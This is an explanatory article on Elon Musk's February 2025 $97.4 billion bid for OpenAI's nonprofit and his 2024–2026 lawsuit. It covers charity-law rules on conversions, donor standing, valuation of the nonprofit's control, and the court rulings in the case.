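# Takeover bids and lawsuits as weapons for reshaping a rival AI lab's governance

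## How control of an AI company can be contested

On 10 February 2025, Elon Musk, his AI company xAI and a group of investment firms offered about $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly refused (O'Brien, 2025, *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion*).

At the time of the takeover bid, Musk was already suing OpenAI over a plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control. Both the bid and the lawsuit concerned a governance change, meaning a change in who controls a company or what its directors must pursue. Both also came from a competitor, since Musk's company xAI (called SpaceXAI in reports from 2026) builds the same kind of product as OpenAI. OpenAI's founders had put a charity in charge so that its mission would come ahead of investors' returns, so a fight over control of the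 company is also about whether that arrangement survives.

### Who decides, and what an outsider can do

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors, who run the business and choose its chief executive. The largest changes, such as merging with another company or rewriting the charter, generally need approval from both shareholders and directors. If one body has the sole power to appoint directors, it can decide most questions alone. At OpenAI, that body was a charity. Regulators can also block a change or attach conditions to it.

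A competitor has no vote in how a rival AI company is governed, but it can make a takeover bid, go to court or complain to a regulator.

An unsolicited bid is an offer that the target's owners or directors did not invite. If the target has tradable shares, the bidder can often appeal directly to the shareholders, though Delaware law gives directors some room to resist. A charity has no shareholders, so a refusal by its directors normally ends the attempt to buy it. The bid may still have an effect, because it puts a public price on something that had none. BusinessWorld's *Musk-led group makes $97.4 billion bid for control of OpenAI* quotes Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), on this point. She said that if OpenAI valued the nonprofit's interests at less than Musk was offering, it would have to show why.

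A lawsuit can stop a transaction outright if the judge grants a preliminary injunction, an order that forbids the transaction while the case runs. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) refused Musk this relief, describing it as "extraordinary and rarely granted". It is easier for a lawsuit to delay a transaction. In *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, Meyer (2025) reported that Michael Dorff, who heads a business law institute at UCLA, saw a pending trial as a considerable obstacle in itself to OpenAI's plan, partly because directors could be personally liable if they went ahead with a conversion that a court later ruled illegal.

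The cheapest way to contest control is to complain to a regulator. For charities, the relevant regulator is the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who supervises charities and can challenge misuse of their assets. In California, anyone may complain, even anonymously. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* lists donors, directors, employees and press reports among the sources of the department's leads. An audit can take from six months to a few years, and the department keeps its findings confidential unless it brings a case. If it does, it can seek to recover money, remove directors or dissolve the charity. These remedies are stronger than most private plaintiffs could hope for, but a competitor who complains has no say in whether the attorney general seeks them.

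### Why a charity is a different kind of target

A charity has no owners. Its directors serve its charitable purpose, and the law permanently commits its assets to that purpose. According to the California Department of Justice, directors who no longer want to run a California charity may dissolve it, but they cannot take back the assets, which must go to another nonprofit with the same or similar aims.

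If the directors of a nonprofit school in California vote to turn it into a business, they need the attorney general's written consent, and all of the school's charitable assets have to pass to another charity with a similar purpose. In practice, the business can keep the classrooms if it pays for them. The attorney general will therefore want to know whether the school has been priced at fair market value, which is what a willing and informed buyer would pay a willing seller, and whether an independent appraiser should check the price. The attorney general will also want to know whether the directors who voted for the change will become shareholders of the new business, because they would then have been setting the price for both buyer and seller.

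The rules for a sale are less strict. Under *California Corporations Code § 5911*, the charity's board must approve the main terms. *Section 5913* requires the charity to give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets outside the usual course of its activities.

These notice and consent rules apply to charities formed in California. OpenAI is headquartered there, but its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so it had to satisfy the attorneys general of both states. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

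It is debatable how far money can settle the matter. If the law's main purpose is to ensure that a charity gets full value for what it gives up, then a competitor's higher offer is a serious objection to a cheaper deal with insiders. Dorff took a stricter view in Meyer's report, saying that a nonprofit is supposed to change its purpose only when the original purpose is defunct, and that OpenAI's was not. On that view, no price from OpenAI's investors or Musk would have been high enough.

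A donor's wishes can bind a charity through a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use donated property only for the charitable purpose for which it was given. If someone leaves money in a will to rescue animals, whoever holds the money may not spend it on anything else. Usually a written document sets up the trust. Musk had no contract or gift agreement with OpenAI, only a series of emails with his co-founders, and the central question of his lawsuit became whether those emails were enough to create a trust.

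A court will consider a claim only if the person bringing it has standing, which is the right to bring that particular claim. For instance, Musk and xAI both alleged that OpenAI had told its investors not to fund competitors. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, held that Musk could not bring this claim himself because any harm would have fallen on xAI, which is legally separate from him.

Standing is a particular difficulty with charities, because a group as broad as "all of humanity" cannot sue on its own behalf. The law lets the attorney general sue for it, and few others. Musk's co-plaintiff was Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who has helped run several of his businesses. The two accused OpenAI of self-dealing, meaning deals in which its own directors had a financial interest. Meyer reported that the judge ruled against them on this point too, because neither was still involved in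 OpenAI.

The remaining route was to ask the attorney general for "relator" status, which lets a private person sue on the attorney general's behalf. Musk and Zilis had pressed California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to join their side, and when he did not respond, they listed him as a defendant. He refused them relator status in April 2025, as OpenAI informed the court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

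The law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) concluded in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. That seems fair, although Musk's main claims failed because he filed them too late, and the jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken faith with its donors.

### OpenAI from 2015 to the conversion plan

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself that December as a nonprofit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman and Musk were its co-chairs. They were also among its funders, who had together committed $1 billion. Much less arrived. OpenAI (2024) put its cash donations at $137 million, with less than a third of that from Musk, which agrees with the figure of around $45 million that Meyer gave for him. (In its 2025 counterclaims OpenAI (2025) attributed a $1 billion pledge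 to Musk himself, the same sum that the original announcement gave for all the funders together.)

At this stage OpenAI had one charity, one board and no investors. This structure came under strain as the researchers found that better AI needed far more computing power than donations could buy. In 2017 Musk fought with Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, over who should control the organisation and how it should raise capital. Musk left the board in February 2018. He maintains that he gave his money on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit, while OpenAI alleges that he had wanted a for-profit structure himself.

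In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a hybrid structure, with a new subsidiary, OpenAI LP, under its nonprofit. The subsidiary was a limited partnership, in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners put in money. The nonprofit became the general partner, and investors and employees became limited partners with capped returns. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their stake, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. That round raised over $100 million, so its investors could together receive more than $10 billion before reaching the cap. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

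Other terms protected the nonprofit's control. Only a minority of its directors could hold a stake in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the investors and the mission might conflict, such as whether to pay investors. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the partnership's duty to the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of its mission and principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

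Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and more than $13 billion over time, according to Murray and Andhov. Like the other investors, it had no vote on how OpenAI was run. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its power under OpenAI's structure to dismiss Altman, citing a loss of confidence in his candour. Within five days, after pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's employees, Altman was back and a new board was taking over. An account of who can change a company's governance should therefore include the people the company cannot do without, even if they have no formal vote.

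The episode also alarmed the investors. Meyer reported that they told Altman they did not want a nonprofit board to be able to put their money at risk again. News of OpenAI's planned conversion came out in the autumn of 2024, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October. OpenAI published its own account on 27 December.

The plan was to turn the capped-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Imagine a PBC whose purpose is safe AI and whose directors hold back a lucrative model for three more months of testing. If shareholders object to the lost revenue, the directors can point to the purpose. But the balance is largely theirs to strike, and they could probably defend an early release as well. xAI itself began as a PBC in March 2023, so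 the form was nothing exotic among AI companies. (Confusingly, California uses the name "public benefit corporation" for its ordinary charities, which are a different thing.)

Under the plan OpenAI described, investors would get ordinary shares, and the public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would trade its interest in the existing for-profit company for PBC shares, "at a fair valuation determined by independent financial advisors". The nonprofit would then hire its own leadership and staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

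OpenAI argued that it needed the conversion to raise capital. In 2019 it had estimated that building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would take about $10 billion. By late 2024 major companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and investors on that scale wanted conventional equity. OpenAI also complained that its existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. Critics saw that restriction as a strength. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the conversion, objected that the plan would produce a typical public benefit corporation alongside an entirely separate philanthropic body with no explicit connection to AI safety.

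Under the plan as proposed, the nonprofit would have given up control of the company and its claim on all profits above the investors' caps. (The version that the two attorneys general allowed in October 2025 left the nonprofit in control.) Neither control nor the claim on profits had a market price. The claim would be worth a great deal if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, and very little otherwise. Control was even harder to value because it included the power to decide whether to release a dangerous system, and nobody had ever sold that power. The plan left the valuation to financial advisers, and a charity regulator would have to judge whether it was fair. An outside offer could influence that judgement even if the nonprofit never intended to sell.

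Musk was a co-founder of OpenAI, a donor and a former director, and he also owned a competitor, xAI. His donations gave him an arguable claim that OpenAI held his money in trust. His time on the board gave him no standing to sue over self-dealing, because he had already left. xAI could sue as a competitor, and it could also join a bid. It is hard to tell Musk's motives as a donor from his motives as a competitor, and the orders that the plaintiffs sought from the US District Court for the Northern District of California support either reading. They asked the judge to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company and to stop any agreement not to invest in OpenAI's competitors, "such as xAI".

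## The $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's nonprofit, February 2025

On 7 January 2025, a month before Musk's group made its offer, his lawyer Marc Toberoff wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, urging them to arrange competitive bidding to establish the fair market value of OpenAI's charitable assets. Reuters' *Musk asks state AGs to auction off OpenAI stake in nonprofit restructuring* (2025) attributed the news to unnamed sources. According to a Financial Times report carried by the NZ Herald, Toberoff argued that only an auction would get the nonprofit the maximum value. An auction could also have helped Musk, since an outsider who won the nonprofit's stake might have gained control of OpenAI.

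No auction followed, and Musk began looking for partners. On 3 February he texted Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which develops its own AI models, and asked whether Zuckerberg was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP [intellectual property] with me and some others". Zuckerberg offered to discuss it "live", and Musk suggested a call the next day. Rogelberg (2026) reported the messages in *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match* after the court unsealed them.

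Musk's approach to Zuckerberg first became public in August 2025, when OpenAI told the court that Musk had disclosed it under oath, according to Daily Sabah's *Musk sought Zuckerberg help for OpenAI bid, court filing shows*. OpenAI said in the filing, also covered by Bloomberg Law's *Musk Tried to Enlist Zuckerberg to Help Finance OpenAI Bid* (2025), that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the offer or took part in it. OpenAI wanted Meta's documents because they might "shed light on the motivations for the bid". CTV News' *Musk sought Zuckerberg help for OpenAI bid, court filing shows* reports that Meta called its communications irrelevant and said OpenAI should ask Musk. Musk's mention of IP suggests an interest in the technology, but a single text message is weak evidence of what he planned to do with it.

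### The terms of the offer

The offer was a four-page letter of intent that Toberoff (2025) sent to OpenAI's ten directors on 10 February. Mathews (2025) reported in *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline* that the letter became public two days later because OpenAI's lawyers filed it in Musk's lawsuit.

Toberoff named seven buyers and mentioned "others". The seven were xAI and the investment firms Atreides Management, Baron Capital Group, Eight Partners VC, Emanuel Capital Management, Valor Management and Vy Fund III. Musk was not listed in his own name, although Mathews reported that he signed the letter. Toberoff did not say how much each buyer would contribute.

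The buyers proposed to acquire "all assets" of the charity, OpenAI, Inc., mainly its control of the operating company and its claim on profits above the investors' caps. They assumed that OpenAI's public statements about the charity's "complete control" of its for-profit subsidiaries were accurate. The charity would have received the money, leaving it with a very large endowment but no longer in control of an AI company.

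The exact figure was $97,375,000,000, which the press rounded to $97.4 billion. The buyers said they "would expect" to pay about that much, based on a "limited review of selected financial and other information", and the final price would depend on negotiation. They anticipated paying entirely in cash and said that the purchase would not depend on borrowing from third parties. But Toberoff enclosed no proof of funds, and the buyers could still withdraw if due diligence did not satisfy them "in [their] sole discretion".

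For that inspection, OpenAI would have had to open its facilities, books and records to the buyers and, on reasonable request, make its staff available. The buyers wanted an audit, a legal and tax review, a close look at OpenAI's financial projections and detailed discussions with its managers. Since xAI was one of the buyers, OpenAI would have been showing all this to a direct competitor. The letter had no confidentiality clause, though the parties could have signed a separate confidentiality agreement.

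While the letter was in force, OpenAI would also have had to make reasonable efforts to run its business in the ordinary course, "consistent with past practices". Acquisition agreements commonly include this term to stop a seller from running down what it is selling. For OpenAI, it could have meant pausing its restructuring. The buyers promised very little in return. Either side could decline to sign a final agreement, and each would pay its own costs.

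The letter would lapse on 10 May 2025, or earlier if the parties signed a final agreement, agreed to stop, or OpenAI refused in writing. The buyers expected to complete the purchase within 30 days of finishing due diligence. This was optimistic, since Delaware's attorney general took more than a year to review OpenAI's own restructuring, according to the Delaware Department of Justice.

### Five days in February

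The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 10 February, and Toberoff released a statement naming the backers. BNN Bloomberg's *Altman Says 'No Thank You' to Musk-Led Group's OpenAI Bid* reported Altman's reply, posted on Musk's social network, X. Altman declined and offered to buy the network, which he called Twitter, for $9.74 billion, a tenth of the group's bid for OpenAI's assets. Musk, who had paid $44 billion for the network, called Altman a "swindler".

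Both sides filed court papers on 12 February, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk, Altman Spar Over $97.4 Billion OpenAI Bid in Court Filings* (2025). OpenAI said that the bid undermined Musk's lawsuit, in which he claimed that the charity's assets could not be "transferred away" for "private gain". Musk's lawyers offered to drop the bid if OpenAI's board would "take the 'for sale' sign off its assets by halting its conversion" (Botros, *Elon Musk says he'll withdraw his $97 billion bid*, 2025). Otherwise, they wrote, the charity had to be "compensated by what an arms-length buyer will pay for its assets", meaning a buyer with no ties to the seller (also quoted in The Hill, *Musk will drop OpenAI offer if it remains a nonprofit*).

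The reply answers the charge of inconsistency. A person can believe that a charity should not sell its assets and that, if it insists on selling, it should get a full price. But accepting Musk's offer to withdraw the bid would have cost OpenAI more than refusing the bid. Investors had put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 on the understanding that OpenAI would become a public benefit corporation within two years, and they could claim their money back if it did not, according to the NZ Herald.

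The board unanimously rejected the bid on 14 February. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, wrote to Toberoff that the court filing had added "new material conditions" to the proposal, according to Oman Observer's *OpenAI board rejects Musk's $97.4 billion offer*. He concluded that the "much-publicized 'bid'" was "in fact not a bid at all". He added that the proposal, "even as first presented", was not in the best interest of OpenAI's mission, according to NBC New York.

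Savitt's first reason is the weaker one. Musk's lawyers had not added any demands to a sale. They had said that he would withdraw if there was no sale, as most buyers would. The second reason was enough by itself, and under the letter of intent, OpenAI's written refusal ended the offer four days after Toberoff made it.

### How a refused offer can still set a price

Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, financial advisers would decide how many shares the nonprofit should get. Toberoff objected in his statement that insiders "negotiating on both sides of the same table" could not determine the value, because OpenAI's leaders ran both the charity and the business that was to compensate it. He had a point, since nobody outside OpenAI had named a price until 10 February.

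After that date, an attorney general reviewing a lower figure could ask why the charity should accept it when an outside group had offered more. OpenAI would then have to match the offer or explain why it did not count. This makes the offer a price-setting bid, one whose main effect, intended or not, is to force another buyer to make that choice. Such a bid works even if the owner rejects it, as long as the regulator takes it seriously.

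The Information reported in October 2024 that the nonprofit would get at least 25% of the new company, a stake then worth $37.5 billion. In late January 2025 the Financial Times put the likely figure at about $30 billion, though OpenAI had not settled on a final price. Musk's group offered 2.6 times the first figure and more than three times the second.

OpenAI meant to pay the nonprofit in shares, so its investors cared about what percentage of the company the nonprofit would receive. The percentage that would match the bid is $97.4 billion divided by the value of the whole company, and it depends heavily on the valuation used.

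| Value of OpenAI | When | Share needed to match the bid |
|---|---|---|
| $157 billion | Funding round of October 2024 | 62% |
| $300 billion | Under discussion in February 2025 | 32% |
| $500 billion | Reported after the October 2025 restructuring | 19% |
| $852 billion | Reported in May 2026 | 11% |

*Elon Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems* (Nolan, 2025) reports the $157 billion and $300 billion valuations. At $157 billion, matching the bid would have given the nonprofit 62% of the company and left 38% for Microsoft, the other investors and the employees combined. They would probably not have agreed to that.

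At a $300 billion valuation, the demand was more manageable but still hard to meet. The reported $30 billion would have been a 10% stake, so raising it to 32% meant taking another 22 percentage points from everyone else. Ghaffary and Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is not for sale*, noted that a higher value for the nonprofit could dilute both existing and new investors. OpenAI was then negotiating a large investment with the Japanese firm SoftBank, so ownership stakes were still under discussion.

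OpenAI's rising valuation eased the problem. At a valuation of $300 billion, a 25% stake would have been worth $75 billion, about $22 billion less than the bid. The same stake would have matched the bid at a valuation of about $390 billion. By the time Bloomberg Government published *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, the valuation was $500 billion, making a 25% stake worth $125 billion. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* puts the valuation at $852 billion. That same month, Brockman testified that the nonprofit held equity worth over $150 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake*.

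The letter of intent had lapsed in February 2025 and contained no formula for raising the price, so any higher floor based on OpenAI's later growth is a guess about an offer that nobody had made. It is plausible that Musk's group, which was willing to pay 32% of OpenAI's value when that value was $300 billion, might have paid the same share of $500 billion, or about $162 billion. Regulators did not decide quickly, which made a fixed offer for a fast-growing company less useful to the bidder.

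### Whether the bid was evidence of value

It is doubtful that Musk's group was the willing and informed buyer that fair market value assumes. The group could withdraw if it disliked what it found, and by its own account it had seen only selected information.

At the trial in spring 2026, with the jury out of the room, Judge Gonzalez Rogers asked Jared Birchall how the group had arrived at its price. Birchall manages Musk's money and had telephoned possible investors about the bid. According to The Verge's *The craziest part of Musk v. Altman*, he said that the total was the only number he had given investors, that it came from the legal team, and that he did not remember who had chosen it. As far as he knew, nobody in the group had documents from inside OpenAI. The judge questioned how he could have helped raise such a sum yet remember so little of the conversations, and told him he was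 "not very convincing today."

If Birchall's account is right, the group priced OpenAI without the analysis that usually precedes a purchase of this size. But he may not have known how the group set the price. The judge decided to strike his testimony about the bid because he had no personal knowledge of it, according to Swift (2026), in *Musk fixer's testimony about $97bn bid for OpenAI will be struck*.

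The bid still has some value as evidence. First offers are usually conditional, because a buyer cannot inspect a private company's books without the seller's permission. The price was also plausible. Investors were discussing a $300 billion valuation for all of OpenAI, and about a third of that is not extravagant for control plus all the profits above the caps. A regulator could reasonably have treated the bid as a reason to question OpenAI's advisers closely, while giving it much less weight than a proper appraisal.

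The $97.4 billion price also included control of OpenAI. Buyers of whole companies commonly pay 20% to 30% more than the shares would otherwise fetch, because they get to run the business. On a company worth $300 billion, that premium would be $60 billion to $90 billion. Subtracting it from the bid leaves about $7 billion to $37 billion for the charity's claim on profits. This calculation is crude, since nobody knows whether the usual premium applies to a company like OpenAI. Still, the remainder is close to what OpenAI was reportedly planning to pay. The two sides may have disagreed more about whether the charity should be paid for giving up control than about what OpenAI was worth.

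Under the plan as it stood in February 2025, the nonprofit was going to lose control of the company, so the price should have included the value of that control. Toberoff argued at the time that the charity deserved fair compensation for "control over the most transformative technology of our time", as O'Brien reported. The argument became much weaker once OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, because a charity does not need to be paid for something it keeps.

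The bidder's identity also makes the figure harder to interpret. The Wall Street Journal reported that xAI might merge with OpenAI after a purchase. A competitor can afford to pay more than an ordinary investor because the purchase would also eliminate a rival. Some of the $97.4 billion may have reflected that buyer-specific benefit, which an appraiser would normally leave out of fair market value.

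### Whether the directors had to take the money

Nolan explained that OpenAI's nonprofit board had no duty to get the best price, only to follow its charter and mission, so it could turn Musk down if it believed that his ownership would not serve them. The board's lawyer, Andrew Nussbaum, also said that the directors' "sole fiduciary duty" was to the mission and that it was "not up to a competitor" to decide what was best for it.

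When the directors of an ordinary Delaware company decide to sell control of it, a rule named after the Revlon case can require them to seek the best price for the shareholders. A charity's directors must instead protect its purpose. Suppose a charity owns a hospital and receives two offers for it, one from a buyer who will keep it open and a higher one from a buyer who wants the land. The directors can take the lower offer, because closing the hospital would defeat the charity's purpose.

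Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, told Bloomberg that OpenAI's board was "on perfectly solid footing to say no", but that the directors could not ignore what the bid meant for the value of the nonprofit's assets. Rose Chan Loui of UCLA had similarly said that the board would have to justify a lower valuation. In their view, the directors could refuse Musk, but would need to defend the price if they then transferred the same assets to OpenAI's investors.

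The directors would have needed to justify accepting the reported $30 billion when Musk had offered about $67 billion more, an enormous sum for almost any charitable cause. They could have argued that the mission was worth more than the difference and that Musk would have damaged it, or that the money was never really on offer. Either argument might have been correct, but they would have had to make it to an attorney general with the power to challenge the deal.

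OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said the company was "not for sale", and it was not looking for a buyer. But under the December plan, the charity would give up control and its claim on future profits in exchange for shares. Taylor said any reorganisation would strengthen the nonprofit. That depended largely on how many shares the nonprofit received, which Musk's side was disputing.

The bid probably gave Musk little leverage. He could not bypass the directors or force them to negotiate, and their written refusal ended the offer. Rob Rosenberg, a lawyer who advises on such matters, doubted that anyone could tell how serious the bid was. He told Bloomberg that Musk was probably "trying to make a statement" and draw attention to OpenAI's plans.

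Any leverage Musk had depended on the two attorneys general. Nolan noted that California could block OpenAI's plan if it decided the nonprofit was getting too little in light of his offer. But neither office had to accept his number, and Delaware's attorney general had said before the bid that she would examine whether the price was fair. Giving a figure to officials who already planned to review the price is useful to a competitor, particularly if they have few others to work with, but it did not give Musk a say in the outcome.

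### What the bid was for

Musk said he wanted OpenAI to return to being "the open-source, safety-focused force for good it once was". His group's letter of intent contained nothing about this goal. Toberoff did not mention safety, open-source software or the charity's mission, but said the buyers would focus on "the key drivers of revenue growth and EBITDA", a common measure of operating profit.

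Musk's group promised nothing in its letter of intent about how it would run OpenAI. A commercial document would not normally be expected to include such a promise, but these directors had a duty only to the mission, so a buyer seeking their agreement had every reason to make one. At the trial, Savitt brought out that xAI was a for-profit business that had not released its newest models as open source, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), implying that Musk would have run OpenAI's assets for profit as well.

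Musk's lawyers and associates gave a more convincing explanation: the bid was meant to influence the price of the nonprofit's assets. Birchall testified that the group wanted to create "a market bid that would need to be considered by the attorney general". He believed that Altman was on both sides of the negotiation and was trying to discount the assets. The judge struck this testimony along with the rest, but it agrees with what Toberoff had written to the attorneys general in January and what Musk's lawyers told the court in February. The offer may still have been sincere. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Musk's lawyers called it "a serious offer", and a bidder can want to raise the price of an asset and also be willing to buy it.

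OpenAI saw the bid as an attack by a competitor. Altman suggested to CNBC that Musk was trying to "slow down a competitor and catch up with his thing". In its counterclaims of April 2025, OpenAI alleged that the bid was a sham. A year later, in a letter covered by Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026), its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the two attorneys general that Musk had repeatedly tried to "wrest control of the nonprofit for his personal gain". These accusations are hard to reconcile, because someone making a sham bid does not intend to gain control. Kwon may have been thinking mainly of Musk's earlier attempts, in 2017 and 2018.

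Musk's motive may not matter much to the charity's beneficiaries, because a higher price would have helped the charity whether he bid out of loyalty to the founding mission or to make his competitor's restructuring more expensive. His motive mattered much more in his lawsuit, where he presented himself as a donor whose trust OpenAI had betrayed. In July 2025 the court allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about the bid because it "may be inconsistent with" Musk's theories of liability, according to the order quoted in Quartz's *Elon Musk asked Mark Zuckerberg to help in bid for OpenAI*.

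Musk later asked the judge to keep the bid out of the trial as irrelevant and prejudicial. She largely refused in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), holding that his credibility and possible financial incentives were "directly at issue". His lawyers had also objected to OpenAI's pretrial questions about the bid, claiming that the conversations were privileged, but they raised the subject themselves at trial. The lawyer examining Birchall asked the question that led him to discuss the bid after being passed a note, which Toberoff eventually admitted writing. The judge stopped the day's testimony to find out what had happened, a pause that Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*, described as precarious for Musk's side. Birchall told her that the bid had been strictly a business deal, which made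 it harder for Musk's lawyers to treat conversations about it as confidential legal advice.

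## Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

When Musk's group made its bid in February 2025, he had been suing OpenAI for almost a year, with one interruption. He first sued in California state court in San Francisco on 29 February 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI of breaking an agreement to run the organisation as a nonprofit. He dropped that case in June and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. In November he expanded the complaint to 26 claims and 107 pages, adding Zilis and xAI as plaintiffs and Microsoft as a defendant.

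Musk mainly alleged that Altman and Brockman had persuaded him to fund OpenAI by promising that it would stay a nonprofit, and had then used his money to build a business that enriched them. A verdict could take years, so he asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the restructuring before OpenAI completed it.

### An injunction refused and a fast trial offered

A plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction generally has to show that he is likely to win at trial and that he will suffer irreparable harm without it. The judge also weighs fairness to both sides and the public interest. On 4 March 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused all four orders that Musk, Zilis and xAI had requested.

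The antitrust requests were the weakest. xAI alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors not to fund competitors, but its motion relied on three newspaper articles, and it could not produce an investor who confirmed this. Altman swore that OpenAI had only warned certain investors that they would lose access to its confidential information if they took an active stake in a competitor. xAI had also raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors, which made it hard to argue that it had been shut out. A second antitrust request concerned two people with ties to both Microsoft and OpenAI's board, but both had left the board before the plaintiffs raised the issue. The self-dealing request failed because Musk and Zilis lacked standing.

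The remaining claim concerned the charitable trust. Musk relied on emails, such as a June 2015 exchange in which Altman proposed a nonprofit "for the good of the world" and Musk replied "Agree on all." Judge Gonzalez Rogers found the emails "highly suggestive" but not enough by themselves, partly because OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit company. She called his chances on this claim a "toss-up", so he had not shown that he was likely to win.

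On everything else she leaned towards Musk. She wrote that if a trust existed, fairness and the public interest would both favour stopping a breach of it. She also agreed that using tax-deductible donations to fund a conversion to a for-profit company causes irreparable harm. However, she remarked in a footnote that Musk's bid "does undermine the claim of irreparable harm", though her decision did not depend on this point.

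She then offered to try the charitable trust claim in the autumn of 2025 and most of the others later, since the full case was unlikely to be ready before 2027 or 2028. According to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest took her to mean that there might well be a trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that she needed more evidence. Local News Matters wrote that the ruling had probably given Musk more than he expected, because he could now obtain OpenAI's internal documents and question its leaders under oath, and OpenAI's investors had a new reason to worry.

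Other lawyers doubted that the emails were enforceable. Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert. She compared Musk to a parent who objects to a grown child's career.

The trial opened in late April 2026, six months after OpenAI had finished restructuring, so Musk could only ask the court to undo the change. A fast trial was therefore a poor substitute for the injunction, which could have prevented the restructuring.

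### Which claims survived in May 2025

Before the injunction ruling, OpenAI and Microsoft had asked the judge to dismiss claims that would fail even if every fact Musk alleged were true, and she had disposed of a few of them in March. On 1 May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, dismissed much of the complaint but kept its central claims.

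The judge held that emails written over several years did not form an express contract, although the parties' conduct might imply one. She dismissed Musk's claim of false advertising under California law because he had helped to write the December 2015 announcement that he said was misleading. The racketeering claims failed because creating subsidiaries and developing technology are not racketeering. The claim that Microsoft assisted a fraud failed because the alleged false promises ran from 2015 to early 2019, and Microsoft did nothing that could have helped OpenAI become a for-profit business until July 2019.

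The fraud claim against OpenAI survived, but OpenAI's argument that Musk had sued too late became increasingly important as the case went on. California allows three years to sue for fraud, and OpenAI argued that this period began in 2019, when Altman told Musk about its first for-profit entity. The judge said that Altman's message had not concerned OpenAI, Inc., the charity central to the alleged promises, so she could not yet conclude that Musk was too late.

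| Claim | May 2025 | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express contract | Dismissed | | |
| Implied contract | Survived | Musk had dropped it in favour of unjust enrichment | |
| Charitable trust | Survived | Sent to trial | Too late |
| Unjust enrichment (OpenAI) | Survived | Sent to trial | Too late |
| Fraud and constructive fraud | Survived | Sent to trial | No longer in the case |
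| Helping a breach of duty (Microsoft) | Survived | Sent to trial | Too late |

Four days after this ruling, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the business after all. Musk's lawyers said they would continue the lawsuit.

### Whether a donor can sue

In October 2025 OpenAI asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim before trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. OpenAI (2025) argued first that Musk had no standing because he had not himself made the cash donations on which he based his claim. Judge Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on 15 January 2026. Her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) contains the fullest discussion of donor standing in the case.

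Traditionally, someone who gives money to a charitable trust cannot sue to enforce it, and the attorney general does so instead. California loosened the rule in 1964, when its supreme court let people with a "special interest" in a charity sue as well, and remarked in passing that donors who attach a purpose to their gifts have such an interest. In 2005 a state appeal court applied this idea to a foundation that had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, allowing it to sue when the university failed to appoint a qualified surgeon. The *Restatement of Trusts*, a widely used summary of American trust law, once expressly excluded donors from those who could sue, but has expressly included them since 2012. The judge in Musk's case followed the newer version, as she had in a footnote the previous March.

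OpenAI also objected that Musk had given up any interest in the money he donated, because he had sent it through intermediaries. He had given about $38 million (the judge had used a figure of more than $44 million in 2025). Most of the intermediaries were donor-advised funds, accounts at a financial firm that let a donor take the tax deduction at once and recommend later where the money should go. The firm legally owns the money in the meantime.

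The judge disagreed because Musk had kept the right to advise, had used it to direct the money to OpenAI, and was suing the charity that received it. She wrote that denying standing to donors who give through an intermediary would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts". She also rejected OpenAI's argument that the California statute on charitable trusts did not apply to a Delaware corporation, because OpenAI had its headquarters and main activities in California.

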